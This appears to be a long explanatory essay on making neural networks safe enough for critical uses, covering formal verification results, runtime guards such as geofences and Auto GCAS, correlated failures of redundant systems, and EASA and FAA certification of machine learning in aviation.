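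Vision transformers are hard to verify for a different reason, which is that they use operations more complicated than ReLUs. They have the same basic design as large language models. The two in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and the proofs allow each pixel to change by at most one level in 255. One tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 of these problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so it would probably not expose a false proof. ACT's result therefore needs independent confirmation.

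Problem designers also often leave out easy cases, so these percentages don't estimate how often a tool would succeed on a new network. Ladner and colleagues describe a fairer test, in which six image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify were each run on 10,000 images. One network, trained to tolerate changes of two levels per pixel, classified 83.5 percent of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that its answer was both correct and stable for 66 percent. Another, trained to tolerate eight levels, classified only 57 percent correctly, with proofs for 35 percent. Greater tolerance greatly reduced accuracy, so the detector's developers would have to decide whether a proof about brightness justified missing more aircraft.

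The verification tools can also be wrong. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee Reluplex's answers because of rounding errors. Many newer tools still treat computer arithmetic as exact, so a proof with a very thin margin might not hold on the computer that runs the network. In the 2026 competition, the tool in fourth place received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The winner received one, on a set of problems in which the designers had hidden counterexamples. The organisers want every tool eventually to produce a proof that a separate program can check, which would reduce the need to trust the tool itself.

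### Proofs about power flows

Grid operators could ask for proofs about two kinds of neural network. One kind classifies the state of a grid as secure or insecure, and Andreas Venzke and Spyros Chatzivasileiadis developed ways to verify such classifiers. The other predicts an optimal power flow, the cheapest set of generator outputs that meets demand without breaking any limit. Operators can calculate this exactly, but a trained network can approximate it much faster.

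The competition includes nine power-flow networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters. Their inputs are the active and reactive power that each load draws, 22 to 402 numbers in all, so the test grids have roughly 11 to 201 loads. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, refuted six and left one unsolved.

These properties are easy to write down because they come from physics and equipment ratings. The power entering each point of the grid must equal the power leaving it, and line flows, generator outputs and voltages must stay within limits. The designers built these equations into the network that the tools verify, so the tools can calculate how badly a predicted solution would break each rule.

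The guarantee still establishes only that the worst violation stays below a chosen tolerance when demand varies slightly around one known pattern. The designers acknowledge that their modelled variations in demand don't exactly match physical laws. A line outage changes the equations, so an operator who wanted a guarantee for the N-1 criterion would need further proofs for each possible loss. The equations also assume that equipment behaves as modelled, which it did not in Spain on 28 April 2025.

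### Properties that nobody can write down

Stating the property to be proved is a separate problem that faster tools won't solve. An engineer can easily specify "every image within one brightness level of this photograph". But proving that a car always detects pedestrians would require a mathematical description of every image that contains a pedestrian, which nobody has.

Proofs about individual photographs are a poor substitute for understanding the network. If a pedestrian takes half a step, the pixels at the edge of her coat may change from dark to bright, by a hundred levels or more. The next camera frame then lies far outside the region the proof covers around the first. Proving the property for a million photographs would therefore not guarantee that it holds for the next pedestrian.

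Researchers have tried to describe images through the process that creates them. One set of problems in the competition uses a trained generator that draws a road scene from five numbers: the distance to the car ahead and four that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools have to prove that this estimate stays close to the true distance across a range of values for all five numbers. This property is much closer to what a driver cares about than a limit on pixel changes. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted twelve. But the proofs apply only to pictures that the generator can draw, so they don't cover an overturned lorry if it never draws one.

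Another set, for indoor robots, uses detailed 3D scans of rooms to work out how an image changes when the camera moves. The tools proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements were very small, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Durand and colleagues mention two methods that handle changes such as brightness and scale. One drawback is that these methods either change how developers train the network or need a complete model of how the camera forms an image, which may be impractical.

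### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a far more ambitious use of proof, which they called guaranteed safe AI. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

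Bak and Tran's analysis is a small example of the same structure, though they did not describe it that way. Their world model was the equations of motion for two aircraft, their specification required the aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart, and their verifier worked backwards from the collisions. The 2026 competition has similar examples, including controllers for simple machines described by two to six variables, such as position and speed. The tools had to check whether a safety rule holds everywhere in a bounded set of states. α,β-CROWN settled all twelve of these problems, proving the rule in six and refuting it in six.

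Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative" and prefer to surround the learned parts with simpler components that limit the damage. Pedestrians are hard to describe, which supports their judgement. A world model for a self-driving car would have to include people, weather and other drivers, and a specification would have to define what counts as harm to people.

Supporters can reply that nobody has to understand the network itself, because the proof concerns what the network does and not why. A cautious world model could also allow for the intruder turning at any moment instead of predicting its path, though this would lead to more unnecessary avoidance manoeuvres. Supporters also expect AI to do much of the work of writing the models and proofs.

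Some evidence supports the last point. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, solved 3,108 problems without a penalty. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that the AI wrote the program from their instructions. This is impressive, but the organisers supplied the networks and the properties. The competition could also catch many wrong answers by comparing tools and checking counterexamples, whereas there is no comparable way to discover that a world model has left something out.

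If the approach worked, it could supply the prior confidence that a network's test record can't, but that confidence would depend on the world model used in the proof. If engineers are only 90 percent sure that their model includes every way a collision could happen, even a flawless proof can't by itself make them more than 90 percent sure that the system is safe. Bak and Tran's model leaves out intruders that turn, so a proof of safety in that model would not show that an aircraft is safe from a turning intruder.

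## Can conventional software guard a learned component?

A runtime guard only has to deal with the situation the system is in, while a proof has to cover every situation a network might meet. Suppose a network flies the unmanned cargo aircraft, which may only fly over an area of empty farmland. Ordinary software can track the aircraft's position and, if it gets too close to the edge, take over the controls and turn it back. Engineers can trace, test and certify this software in the usual way, without knowing why the network flew towards the edge.

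### From Simplex to a standard

In this design, the learned component proposes an action, and a monitor uses a simple model of the system to check whether the action could break a safety limit. If it could, a switch gives control to a backup instead. The backup may fly less efficiently, but engineers have assured the safety of the backup, the monitor and the switch.

The idea began as a safe way to upgrade control software while it was running. Researchers proposed it in 1998 as the Simplex architecture, according to *ASTM F3269* by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha applied it to aerospace, describing it as "using simplicity to control complexity". It lets operators get the performance of a complicated controller without having to trust that controller. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory later called the approach run-time assurance.

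The standards organisation ASTM International published a standard for such guards on unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to aircraft with pilots. It covers any function that developers did not build to aviation's usual standards, including machine learning and off-the-shelf car parts. Manufacturers can use run-time assurance instead of, or alongside, the work that DO-178C requires before flight. The guard only limits what the network has the authority to do, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, and it doesn't make the network itself any easier to verify.

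### Keeping an aircraft inside its area

A geofence is a boundary that an aircraft must stay inside or outside. Engineers can define one as a polygon with coordinates for each corner, or as a point and a distance, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022).

The guard has to act before the aircraft reaches the boundary, because turning takes room. If the cargo aircraft flies at 50 metres per second and banks at 30 degrees, the radius of its turn is

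r = v² / (g × tan 30°) = 50² / (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 440 metres

When it flies straight at the boundary, it therefore needs:

| Cause | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Two seconds to detect the problem and start the turn | 100 m |
| The turn itself | 440 m |
| A wind of 10 metres per second towards the boundary | 170 m |
| Total | 710 m |

The designers might add a margin and have the guard act 800 metres from the boundary. ASTM calls this line the trigger threshold.

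Suppose the network flies the aircraft across the threshold. The guard first checks its own input data, for example by rejecting a compass heading of 400 degrees or a position that jumps 5 kilometres in a second. The monitor then detects that the aircraft has crossed the threshold, and the switch gives control to the backup, which turns the aircraft round. The network can take over again once the aircraft is safely inside. If it did so at 800 metres, it might head straight back towards the boundary, and control would keep switching between the network and the backup. The designers can prevent this by making the switch wait until the aircraft is, say, 1,200 metres from the boundary. If the aircraft crosses the boundary, the guard has failed, whatever the network did.

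In a square area with sides of 10 kilometres, the margin confines the network to the inner 8.4 by 8.4 kilometres, a loss of 29 percent of the space. A guard that recalculates the threshold from the aircraft's speed and direction would lose less space, because an aircraft flying parallel to the boundary needs little room. ASTM allows this but warns that moving thresholds may be imprecise and need a safety margin of their own.

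ASTM also requires designers to work out where the guard is effective:

guard's coverage = (all states that some monitor can judge) ∩ (all states that some backup can recover from)

For example, a monitor that relies on satellite navigation doesn't cover places without a signal, and a backup that can't turn safely below 35 metres per second doesn't cover slower flight. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that designers must then add another monitor or backup, or forbid the aircraft to operate in those conditions.

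The German Aerospace Center used a geofence guard in a feasibility study of low-flying cargo drones. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the guard's backup ends the flight to keep the drone from flying over a populated area. Ending the flight is much simpler than turning back, but it is acceptable only because the ground below is empty.

### How much the guard lets developers skip

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the guard must meet the development assurance level that the network's function would otherwise need. If a mistake by the network could be catastrophic, the guard must meet level A. They add that developers should be able to change the network after certification without repeating most of the approval work, which would suit those who retrain their networks every month.

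It is less clear how little assurance the network itself needs. ASTM's standard accepts functions with no conventional assurance. But Fenn and colleagues point out that under aviation's current development process, the function behind a level A guard must still meet level C, and a trained network can't meet the objectives that depend on low-level requirements. The process also requires the guard to detect every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions, which they doubt is feasible. For the most critical functions, a guard therefore reduces the certification problem but does not remove it.

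### Guards that have flown

The geofence is easy to guard. Engineers can write the limit down exactly, and the guard has its own source of position data. The aircraft can still turn back when the guard acts, and false alarms should be rare if the planned route stays well inside the boundary.

The same is true of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US Air Force F-16 fighters, which stops pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. These crashes often happen because a pilot has lost consciousness or become disoriented, and they account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It acts only at the last moment, so it rarely interrupts deliberate low flying, and the pilot can override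 it.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, then installed on more than 600 F-16s, with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, and their counts appear to be several years old. Nobody can be certain that a pilot would have crashed without it, but in at least one case the pilot was unconscious and heading for the ground.

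ASTM uses a ground-collision avoidance system as an example of run-time assurance, with the pilot as the unassured component. The system is good evidence that such a guard can work in service, but a network might trigger it far more often than a trained pilot would, or in more unusual attitudes that are harder for the backup to recover from.

A newer guard intervenes more gradually. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested it on a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base. At each moment, the guard simulates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started now. If the simulated aircraft stays within all its limits and ends in a known safe condition, such as level flight, the present state is safe. As the aircraft gets closer to a state from which the backup couldn't recover, the guard mixes more of the backup's commands into the pilot's.

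The team flew 14 test scenarios on five flights, with limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and the guard kept the aircraft within them every time. Here too, the guard was constraining a human pilot. Fourteen successes in 14 attempts show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in five, so the case for this guard rests mostly on its mathematics. The mathematics guarantees safety only if the model of the aircraft is accurate enough.

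Engineers at Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, demonstrated a guard for a neural network that uses a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*). They deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and then ran it in the afternoon. The guard estimated the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, acceleration measurements and conventional image processing, and intervened when the aircraft strayed from the centre line.

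This guard could slow the aircraft as well as stop it. Halving the speed cuts the stopping distance to a quarter, so the network has time to correct itself and the aircraft avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. But Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. They could for taxiing, because several conventional methods can locate an aircraft on a runway.

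### Trusting the network or containing it

Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the dependability perspective. In its pure form, it bases the safety argument entirely on the conventional parts around the learned part. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers try to make the learned part itself good enough through careful training, testing and internal restrictions.

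The dependability perspective resembles an older way of using bought-in software in critical systems, in which engineers who can't inspect a supplier's program limit what it can do. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to start from the dependability perspective, and they complain that work on trustworthiness often lacks a realistic assessment of how much harm a system could do and therefore how much confidence it needs.

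But containing the network protects only against hazards the guard covers. The cargo aircraft could stay inside its geofence and still hit a glider. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems need both perspectives, since some guards can't detect a hazard without using a network.

### When the guard needs a network to see

A guard needs to know what is around the system and how those things will behave. For a car, the physics of braking is well understood. At 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), a car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs

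20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

to stop. If the network reports that the road is clear for 100 metres, the guard will correctly calculate that the car can continue. But if the network has missed a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the calculation is still correct and the car will hit her. The guard has inherited the network's mistake.

Engineers can give the guard its own sensor, such as a radar that triggers the brakes when something is in the way. This doesn't need a neural network, but it covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side collisions at intersections. The guard may also brake unnecessarily. If the main system classifies an object as an empty cardboard box that the car can drive over, the radar may detect only an obstacle and stop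 the car abruptly in traffic.

The fatal Uber accident of 2018 shows why better perception is hard to assure. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce the official investigators' timeline of how the car's sensors classified the woman with the bicycle:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | radar |
| 5.2 | other | lidar |
| 4.2 | vehicle | lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | lidar |
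| 2.6 | bicycle | lidar |
| 1.5 | unknown | lidar |
| 1.2 | bicycle | lidar |

(Lidar measures distances with laser light.) The car had time to brake. At 20 metres per second, it would have been 84 metres away with 4.2 seconds left, nearly three times the stopping distance in the earlier example. But the software never established a path for her, so a guard that relied on its predictions would not have detected that she was about to cross in front of the car.

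A guard could ignore the labels and draw a generous safety zone around every object. This would avoid the confusion between vehicle and bicycle, and the guard could use each object's successive positions to predict where it was going. Bloomfield and Rushby think such a simple model might be more trustworthy than the main one, but find it hard to provide credible assurance for it. The sensors still have to separate a person from the background, and generous zones make a car brake for people who are only standing at the kerb.

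Fenn and colleagues discuss a guard that uses its own sensors to check whether conditions, such as visibility, suit the network. Another disadvantage of separate sensors, according to critics of this design, is that the main system will surely have better perception than the guard. They argue that the guard should therefore use the same sensor data. Sharing data gives the guard a better picture but makes it more likely that the same bad data will mislead both. A monitor could also detect images unlike those in the training data, but many such monitors are themselves trained networks.

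For the cargo aircraft, a guard could catch some of the camera network's mistakes, without analyzing images, by using the positions that many other aircraft broadcast by radio. It would still miss a glider without a transmitter, which is the kind of aircraft for which the camera matters most.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station's normal control system keeps it running efficiently, a second system intervenes if the station nears a limit, and a highly assured shutdown system acts if both fail. A car could likewise have a second learned system that concentrates on safety, with conventional emergency brakes behind it. If the main system made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the second system caught nine out of ten, the brakes would have to act only once in 10,000 hours. Passengers might tolerate abrupt braking if it happened that rarely.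 The safety argument would still depend on the brakes, so it would not cover accidents that braking can't prevent.

Engineers can sometimes change the task so that a conventional guard can protect the system. An autonomous shuttle bus on its own fenced track, for example, doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

### Do two systems multiply their reliability?

If two different networks each miss a hazard once in 10,000 demands, the chance that both miss it on the same demand is one in 100 million only if their failures are independent. The same condition applies to dissimilar flight computers.

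Multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs can greatly underestimate how often they fail together, as Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program showed. Students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. On the million inputs that followed, the average version failed about 700 times, and six versions never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Professional teams might do better than students, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere.

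Hard inputs, which Littlewood and Strigini blamed for such joint failures, can also raise the factor well above ten. Suppose one demand in 1,000 is hard, such as a pale glider against a bright cloud:

| | Hard demands | Other demands | All demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of demands | 0.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Each network fails | 9% | 0.001% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both fail | 0.81% | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 123,000 |

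The networks fail independently within each column of demands. Overall, though, they fail together about 800 times as often as multiplying their individual failure rates would predict, because nearly all their failures occur on the same few demands.

Trained networks have additional reasons to fail together. Their developers may use the same public images, with the same wrong labels and gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite research on altered images that can fool any image classifier, including those developed separately. According to *GURU* (2026), the main common-cause concern in nuclear control systems is a software fault in every identical copy, and the standard defence is to use different designs. A second network with a different design can avoid some faults of the first, but both can still misclassify a hard image.

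Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that combinations of perception systems are more reliable than their individual members, but it is hard to show how much more reliable a particular combination is. To confirm a joint failure rate of one in 100 million directly, testers would need about 300 million representative demands without a joint failure. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can test for modest independence but can't support strong claims of it, because rare situations are too varied. The Cruise taxi accident in San Francisco was one such situation, and two networks could easily both lack training data for it.

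A conventional guard can support a stronger claim than a second network, because engineers may be able to justify confidence that it has no design faults at all. Suppose they are 99 percent confident of this, and the network it guards fails once in 10,000 demands. If the guard has no faults, it will catch every failure, including those on hard demands. Even if a faulty guard would miss every one of the network's failures, the probability of an uncaught failure is at most

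0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

or one in a million demands, leaving aside hardware failures. The calculation doesn't require the two systems to fail independently, only that the engineers' doubt about the guard has nothing to do with how often the network fails. But it does require the guard to receive accurate information. A geofence guard with good navigation data can meet that condition, whereas a guard that relies on a network to find pedestrians can't.

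## What will aviation regulators accept from machine learning?

For now, EASA accepts a trained network only if it learns from labelled examples, finishes learning before it flies, and contains nothing that needs assurance level A or B. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer quote these limits from the agency's guidance in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The camera detector is too critical to qualify because it is the cargo aircraft's only protection against collisions. It might qualify in a light aircraft if it only warns the pilot about traffic, the pilot is also looking out of the window, and its failures would be classed as major at worst.

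In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also sorts AI systems into levels by how much they do without a person. These levels are separate from the development assurance levels A to E.

| AI level | What the system does | What a traffic detector might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Count aircraft in old recordings |
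| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Warn the pilot |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Start a turn while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Steer an aircraft that has no pilot |

### From a V to a W

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side, code at the bottom and the matching checks up the right side. The detector does not fit this V because it lacks the low-level requirements that belong near the bottom.

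EASA fills the gap with what it calls learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to justify confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The finished network must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with new inputs and small disturbances. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe this work as a second V, covering data, training and validation, which turns the whole process into a W.

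| Stage | Pitch computer | Traffic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Define the function | Written requirements | Written requirements and a range of operating conditions |
| Add the detail | Low-level requirements | Data requirements, and data that meet them |
| Build it | A programmer writes code | A training procedure sets the weights |
| Check the design | Engineers review the code against its requirements | Developers test the trained network on separate data |
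| Check the product | Engineers test the program on the aircraft's computer | Developers convert the network for the aircraft's computer and test it again |

The fourth row shows the biggest departure from the V. A reviewer can reject a line of the pitch computer's code because it contradicts a requirement, even if every test passes. The detector's developers can rely only on test results, so their argument depends much more on the quality of the data.

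### One detector, step by step

The developers start with the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the detector has to work. They might choose daylight, visibility of at least 5 kilometres and closing speeds of up to 250 knots. An aircraft detected 3 kilometres away arrives in about 23 seconds at that speed, but in about 15 seconds at 400 knots, so including faster traffic might require a longer detection range. Werner, Christensen and colleagues point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that learning assurance rests on definitions like these, but that developers have had little guidance on how to write them.

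Each condition then determines what data is needed. If the domain includes low sun, the developers need images of aircraft near a low sun. EASA's objectives cover the completeness and accuracy of the data and the correctness of the labels. Developers must also keep the training, validation and test data independent. For video, this means dividing the data by flight. If one frame goes into the training set and the next, taken a thirtieth of a second later, goes into the test set, the network can pass the test because it has memorized a nearly identical image.

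EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the network might perform on new data than in the test. Suppose the detector may miss at most 5 percent of aircraft, and it misses 2 percent of the 100,000 in its test images. If the images are independent, the formula for held-out examples gives a margin of 0.43 percentage points, and the detector passes easily. But suppose the images come from only 500 encounters, with 200 frames of each. Frames from one encounter are nearly identical, so the evidence is closer to 500 independent examples than to 100,000. The margin is then

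√(ln 40 / (2 × 500)) ≈ 6.1 percentage points

and the true miss rate could be as high as 8.1 percent. To reduce the margin to 3 points, the developers would need about 2,050 separate encounters. They would also need to choose those encounters to represent the operational design domain.

After these tests, the developers freeze the network and convert it for the aircraft's computer. Training computers often store each weight to about seven significant digits, whereas a small processor may allow only 256 values. If those values run from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.0123 becomes about 0.016. Across millions of weights, such changes mostly cancel out, but the developers must show that the conversion has not made the detector worse. If they later change the processor or the software tools, they must work out which checks to repeat.

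EASA also requires two kinds of explanation. Engineers and investigators need enough information to diagnose a wrong output. Pilots need to understand a warning in time to act on it, so the detector might show the camera image with a box around the other aircraft. Neither kind requires anyone to explain each weight in the network. Where nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

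The last step continues for as long as the detector is in use. According to EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can follow. An operator could check the detector against aircraft that broadcast their positions by radio. If it missed 2 percent of these in testing but misses 4 percent in its first year of service, its performance has worsened, at least for aircraft with transmitters.

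The detector can't correct itself during this time, because EASA does not permit learning in operation. Developers have to retrain it on the ground and introduce the result as a controlled change. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops such a detector, told Scerri that the company verifies the network on separate data and "locks" it before loading it into the aircraft, and can send out improved versions later.

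### From a research project to proposed rules

Daedalean helped to develop the process that it now has to follow. In 2020, a joint project between EASA and the company proposed learning assurance, with a camera system that guides a pilot to a runway as the example. A second project, which lasted ten months and ended in May 2021, developed the concept further, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*. EASA's report on that project works through a traffic detector, including its hazard assessment and ways to recognise unfamiliar images in flight. EASA gained practical knowledge that it could hardly have got without a developer. But a likely applicant helped to design the test, which is one reason to want outside comment on the results.

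EASA published its first concept paper, for Level 1 systems, in December 2021, after a public consultation. Concept papers are guidance and are not binding by themselves, but EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, gave this one legal force in individual projects. Applicants who wanted to use a neural network had to show that they met every applicable objective in the concept paper.

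A second edition in March 2024 added Level 2. EASA cautioned that the 283-page document was not yet definitive or detailed guidance, and that following it would not guarantee approval. It also observed that some applicants were moving back towards knowledge-based (symbolic) AI, which reasons from facts and rules that people can read, because of aviation's safety standards.

EASA proposed its first rules for AI in aviation on 10 November 2025. It wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act and intends them as a general framework that it can extend across aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the rules cover Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning (learning with and without labelled answers). EASA had at first accepted only supervised learning, and it still intends to cap how critical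 a learned function may be.

These rules are not yet in force. Public comments closed in March 2026, and on 10 September AVweb reported that EASA still had to publish its responses. A second proposal will then connect the general framework to the existing regulations for each area, such as aircraft design or air traffic control. Meanwhile, EASA continues to set requirements project by project.

On 3 June 2026 EASA also published a draft third edition of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. This creates a new assurance problem because there are no labelled answers to check. For example, an avoidance system rewarded only for preventing collisions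 may learn to make violent turns that injure passengers. Developers would therefore have to justify the reward as carefully as a written requirement.

EASA has published guidance on Level 3 systems, but approvals may be years away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for Level 2 systems, or for Level 3 systems that a person can override. He gave 2050 as the date for systems that nobody can override.

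The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants firmer limits. It told Halldale that AI should have no operational authority in safety-critical settings at its current level of maturity. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable and wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as everything else on an aircraft. Taken literally, these demands would exclude most neural networks. EASA also insists that AI must not lower safety expectations, but it is willing to accept different evidence of safety.

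### Still no certified traffic detector

Daedalean's detector has two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. PilotEye supplements existing traffic systems by looking for things such as birds, gliders and parachutes, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The trade publication AIN (2025) reported in June that the company was seeking level C certification for both versions. By then, EASA and the FAA had completed two of the four audits.

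The detector's expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. Daedalean once planned for 2023. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, gave early 2025, and AIN's article gave the end of 2025. Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI programme, then said early 2026 was possible, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

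Neither regulator appears to have announced a certificate by early October 2026. EASA's conference paper that September described AI assistance for aircrew as something developers were still exploring, and did not mention an approved product. Another candidate for certification was a system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of a runway. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected it to be approved before traffic detection.

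The delay doesn't show that the detector failed an audit, since Daedalean also changed hands during this period. ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026) reports that the new owner plans to use Daedalean's technology in interceptors, cruise missiles and drones as well as civil aircraft, so certification may no longer be the most urgent task. But until a regulator publishes an approval, nobody outside the project can see how much evidence is enough.

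Daedalean originally planned to upgrade its landing system to level B by 2024, so that the system could land an aircraft by itself in an emergency. EASA's current limits rule that out.

### The American approach

The FAA started later than EASA and is learning from individual products before it writes general guidance, whereas EASA is writing a general framework and applying it to products. The FAA's 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, keeps existing methods unless they are clearly insufficient. It recommends starting with narrow functions of low criticality, such as advice at level D, and gaining experience with cargo flights, drones and experimental aircraft.

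The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" systems, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. The FAA will begin with learned systems, as EASA does. Both regulators intend to rely on industry standards where they can. But EASA's framework includes an assessment of ethics and public acceptance, which has no counterpart among the FAA's seven guiding principles.

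In one American project, Collins Aerospace and the FAA have already agreed on how to show compliance for a small neural network, a step short of certifying a product. The network recommends a cruising altitude and replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial because it was only level D and the pilot could ignore its advice. Collins submitted a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The two sides then used an issue paper, the FAA's usual document for settling a new certification question, to record what evidence would be sufficient.

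The altitude network is also a much easier case than a network that interprets camera images. If the algorithm it replaces gives a trustworthy answer for any flight, developers can use it to generate as many correctly labelled examples as they want. Nobody has an algorithm that can label photographs of gliders as reliably.

The difference between EASA and the FAA matters most to manufacturers that want to sell in both markets. Daedalean dealt with it by having both regulators examine its detector at the same time.

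### Why existing rules can reach level D

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, argue that a level D network doesn't need new rules. They reviewed the objectives in DO-178C and related standards and found that a network could meet every one that applies at this level.

The argument depends on system engineers training the network and freezing it before they hand it to the software team. The software team then treats the network itself as the low-level requirements, since a list of multiplications and additions is exact enough for a programmer to turn into code. DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, sets a precedent by letting engineers use an executable model of a design in the same way.

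The high-level requirements are still written in ordinary text. For example, the altitude network might be required to recommend an altitude within 1,000 feet of the best one on a specified set of flights. Testers can check this without knowing what any weight does. Planning, version control and quality assurance also work much as they do for other software, although the data sets are larger.

At level D, DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements and does not require structural coverage, so developers don't have to trace a model's weights to anything. The same rules apply to conventional level D software.

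Some of the argument depends on how developers classify a neural network's weights. Dmitriev and colleagues treat them as part of the design. Weights also seem to fit DO-178C's category for data files that change a program's behaviour, such as configuration tables, but developers would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network.

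This solution stops working at level C, because the objectives for low-level requirements apply there. Developers must show that these requirements are accurate and consistent, that they trace to the high-level requirements, and that the tests cover them. Reviewers can't do this for millions of weights. Dmitriev and colleagues think running the network on test data could help with some of these objectives, but not with traceability or coverage. Statement coverage doesn't help either, because a single image achieves it. Learning assurance has to replace these checks before networks can move from level D to level C.

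### An industry standard with the same ceiling

SAE International and EUROCAE, the industry bodies behind many aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to agree on methods for approving machine learning. Their standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, treats the neural network and the data processing around it as a single unit, the "machine learning constituent". Existing standards still apply to the aircraft and system that contain this unit and to the ordinary software and hardware that run it.

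SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a progress report to the FAA, gives nearly the same limits as EASA. Developers may use the standard only for supervised learning, with no learning in service, and only if the hazard assessment gives level C or lower. A later edition will cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June, and warned that the schedule could change. Zietsman's 2026 paper still describes the standard as in preparation.

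### Can statistics get past level C?

For a trained network, most of the evidence in this process is statistical, and critics object that statistics can't support the higher levels. The numbers are on their side. Under the 3/t rule, the failure rates that regulators allow would require these test times without a failure:

| Worst effect | Limit per hour | Hours for 95% confidence | With 100 systems on test |
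|---|---|---|---|
| Major (level C) | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 125 days |
| Hazardous (level B) | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic (level A) | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,420 years |

An assurance level doesn't imply a failure rate, so no rule requires a level C network to pass such a test. But in the table, the regulators' cap falls roughly where testing becomes impractical and developers have to rely on understanding the design.

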